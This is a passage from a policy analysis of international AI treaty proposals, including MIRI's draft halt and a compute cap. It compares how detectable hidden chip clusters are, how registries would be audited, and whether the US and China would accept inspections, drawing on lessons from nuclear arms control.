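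MIRI concedes in its draft that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, and that the treaty would end the US lead and could expose secrets. It argues that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and governments do not tolerate even a 10 percent chance of extinction in any other field. States that doubt this danger might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or war. The United States and China could each rely on their own inspectors and intelligence agencies. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI, or face sanctions.

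This argument does not depend on who is ahead, so it is more durable than Plan A's case for China. But it is unlikely to persuade leaders who do not believe in the danger, and Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a conspiracy to help China.

### A modest cap and a full halt

The two plans differ on how many hidden chips B can tolerate. Plan A measures the hidden share of the world's computing. MIRI's draft argues that the danger comes from the absolute number, since a hidden cluster is just as powerful when other clusters are larger. Which measure is right depends on the rule. The next table gives the number of H100s that could break each limit in one year.

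| Limit on operations | H100s needed | Approximate power | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 40,000 | 56 MW | Fairly good |
| 10²⁶ | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | Uncertain, and poor if someone is hiding the site |
| 10²⁴, as in MIRI's draft | 40 | 0.06 MW | Almost none |

With a cap of 10²⁷, B could leave most of the search for hidden sites to satellites and intelligence agencies and concentrate on what A's declared data centers were doing. MIRI's limit would require B to find groups of chips that fit in a single room. It would also make registries less useful, because inspectors would have to notice much smaller numbers of missing chips. In a registry of a million chips, they would have to check about 750 at random for a 95 percent chance of noticing that 4,000 were missing, but more than 70,000 if only 40 were missing.

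At declared sites, however, a halt can be less intrusive to verify than a cap. If the halt requires all the chips to be off, B needs only power readings and occasional visits, whereas under a cap B must know what each chip has been doing. MIRI's draft lacks this advantage because it lets people keep using existing models.

A modest cap is therefore easier to verify and accept, but A and B would have to keep lowering it to prevent the same abilities. If the computing needed for those abilities falls threefold each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ in two years. B would then have to worry about 440 or so hidden H100s instead of 4,000. A and B could slow this change by limiting research, but limits on research are harder to verify than limits on computing. They could also leave the cap unchanged and accept that it would prevent less each year, which may be the more likely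 result of a negotiation.

### Whether acceptance can grow

Supporters of strong packages know that governments would refuse such packages today, but they expect this to change after a crisis or through a series of smaller agreements.

Astral Codex Ten takes the first view, citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready. The best evidence for this is that many states accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocols on nuclear inspections after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons program. Fear of AI has already influenced governments a little. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda. That summit produced the incident channel.

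But a crisis can also destroy verification, as Russia's war in Ukraine did to New START. Iraq's program alarmed many governments at once, while the war set the treaty's two parties against each other. An AI accident could have either effect. If an American model caused serious damage in China, Beijing might demand inspections or race to build its own defenses.

The gradual route begins with steps that few governments would refuse. Belfield would start with a registry and unique chip identifiers, then add a record of each chip's owners and random audits, and only later put security features in the hardware. Belfield warns that building such institutions could take years or decades. MIRI's draft also has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. Harack and colleagues argue that early investment in verification could lower its costs and ease security concerns, giving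 governments more options later.

The Soviet Union accepted such inspections in the INF Treaty after refusing them for decades, which supports this view. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. However, some supporters of a first step do not want to go further. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor talks between the two countries but want to limit them to a modest exchange of technical practices, without arms control-style negotiations.

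Skeptics think that rivals will refuse any package strong enough to matter. Four days before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI. The summit produced an incident channel but no verification, so the forecast was right about verification, which matters most here.

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing them, and that AI regulation would handicap the United States more than China. China's trade record is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it is a weaker argument against inspections and monitoring devices, which are meant for parties that expect each other to cheat.

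A harder problem is who would be ahead when the agreement took effect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China. On these views, China would reject a freeze that preserved the American lead, and at least one leading American developer would oppose the tie that Plan A offers. Better monitoring cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the terms of the deal. Salib wants Washington to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal, but Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay, which combined a slowdown with chip restrictions, suggests that threats could make a deal harder to reach.

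The skeptics' best evidence is recent nuclear history. New START has no successor, and a 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document. Perry World House thinks the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers" instead of two superpowers. The United States and Russia let inspections lapse despite decades of experience with them, so acceptance can later shrink.

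States have come to accept checks they once refused, as the optimists claim, but too slowly for AI. Even after decades, the INF inspections required a new Soviet leader and a redesigned system. For the next few years, the skeptics have the better case about the third and fourth packages. A registry with sampled inspections has better prospects, since rivals have accepted something very similar for missiles. A crisis could speed up acceptance, but if it happened before the monitoring tools were ready, governments that wanted strong assurance would have little choice but to switch chips off.

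### Whether the most intrusive part decides

If a state has to accept every element of a package, one element that it will not accept under any circumstances is enough to block the package, and that element may not be the most intrusive one. Resident evaluators and off-chip devices both score 6 for intrusiveness, yet Anthropic has let evaluators in, while no developer or government has publicly offered to host a rival's devices. China's regulator objected to tracking functions in chips, although these functions score only 3.

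States also accept things they dislike when the rest of the deal is good enough. The Gulf states accepted close American oversight to get chips, and China let its companies buy H200s that came with American conditions. Beijing might therefore accept inspections that it would refuse on their own if the package also offered China better access to chips. But burdens add up, so a state could reject a package of several mild checks even though it would accept any one of them.

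Negotiators can also remove the part that causes the trouble. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which weakened the agreement. The INF negotiators dropped inspections anywhere at any time but made up for some of the loss with a sensor that revealed less. The skeptics are right about packages that can be saved only by removing a part without replacing it.

Some of the most intrusive parts of the two plans seem removable with little loss. MIRI's draft already allows a presumption of approval for certain safe activities. Extending this to every run that used approved methods would take away most of a rival's power to block training, and inspectors would still see the code. Inspectors' continuing access to the chips would be much harder to give up, because B has no other way to know what A's running chips are doing until off-chip monitoring or attestation works well enough for rivals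 to rely on.
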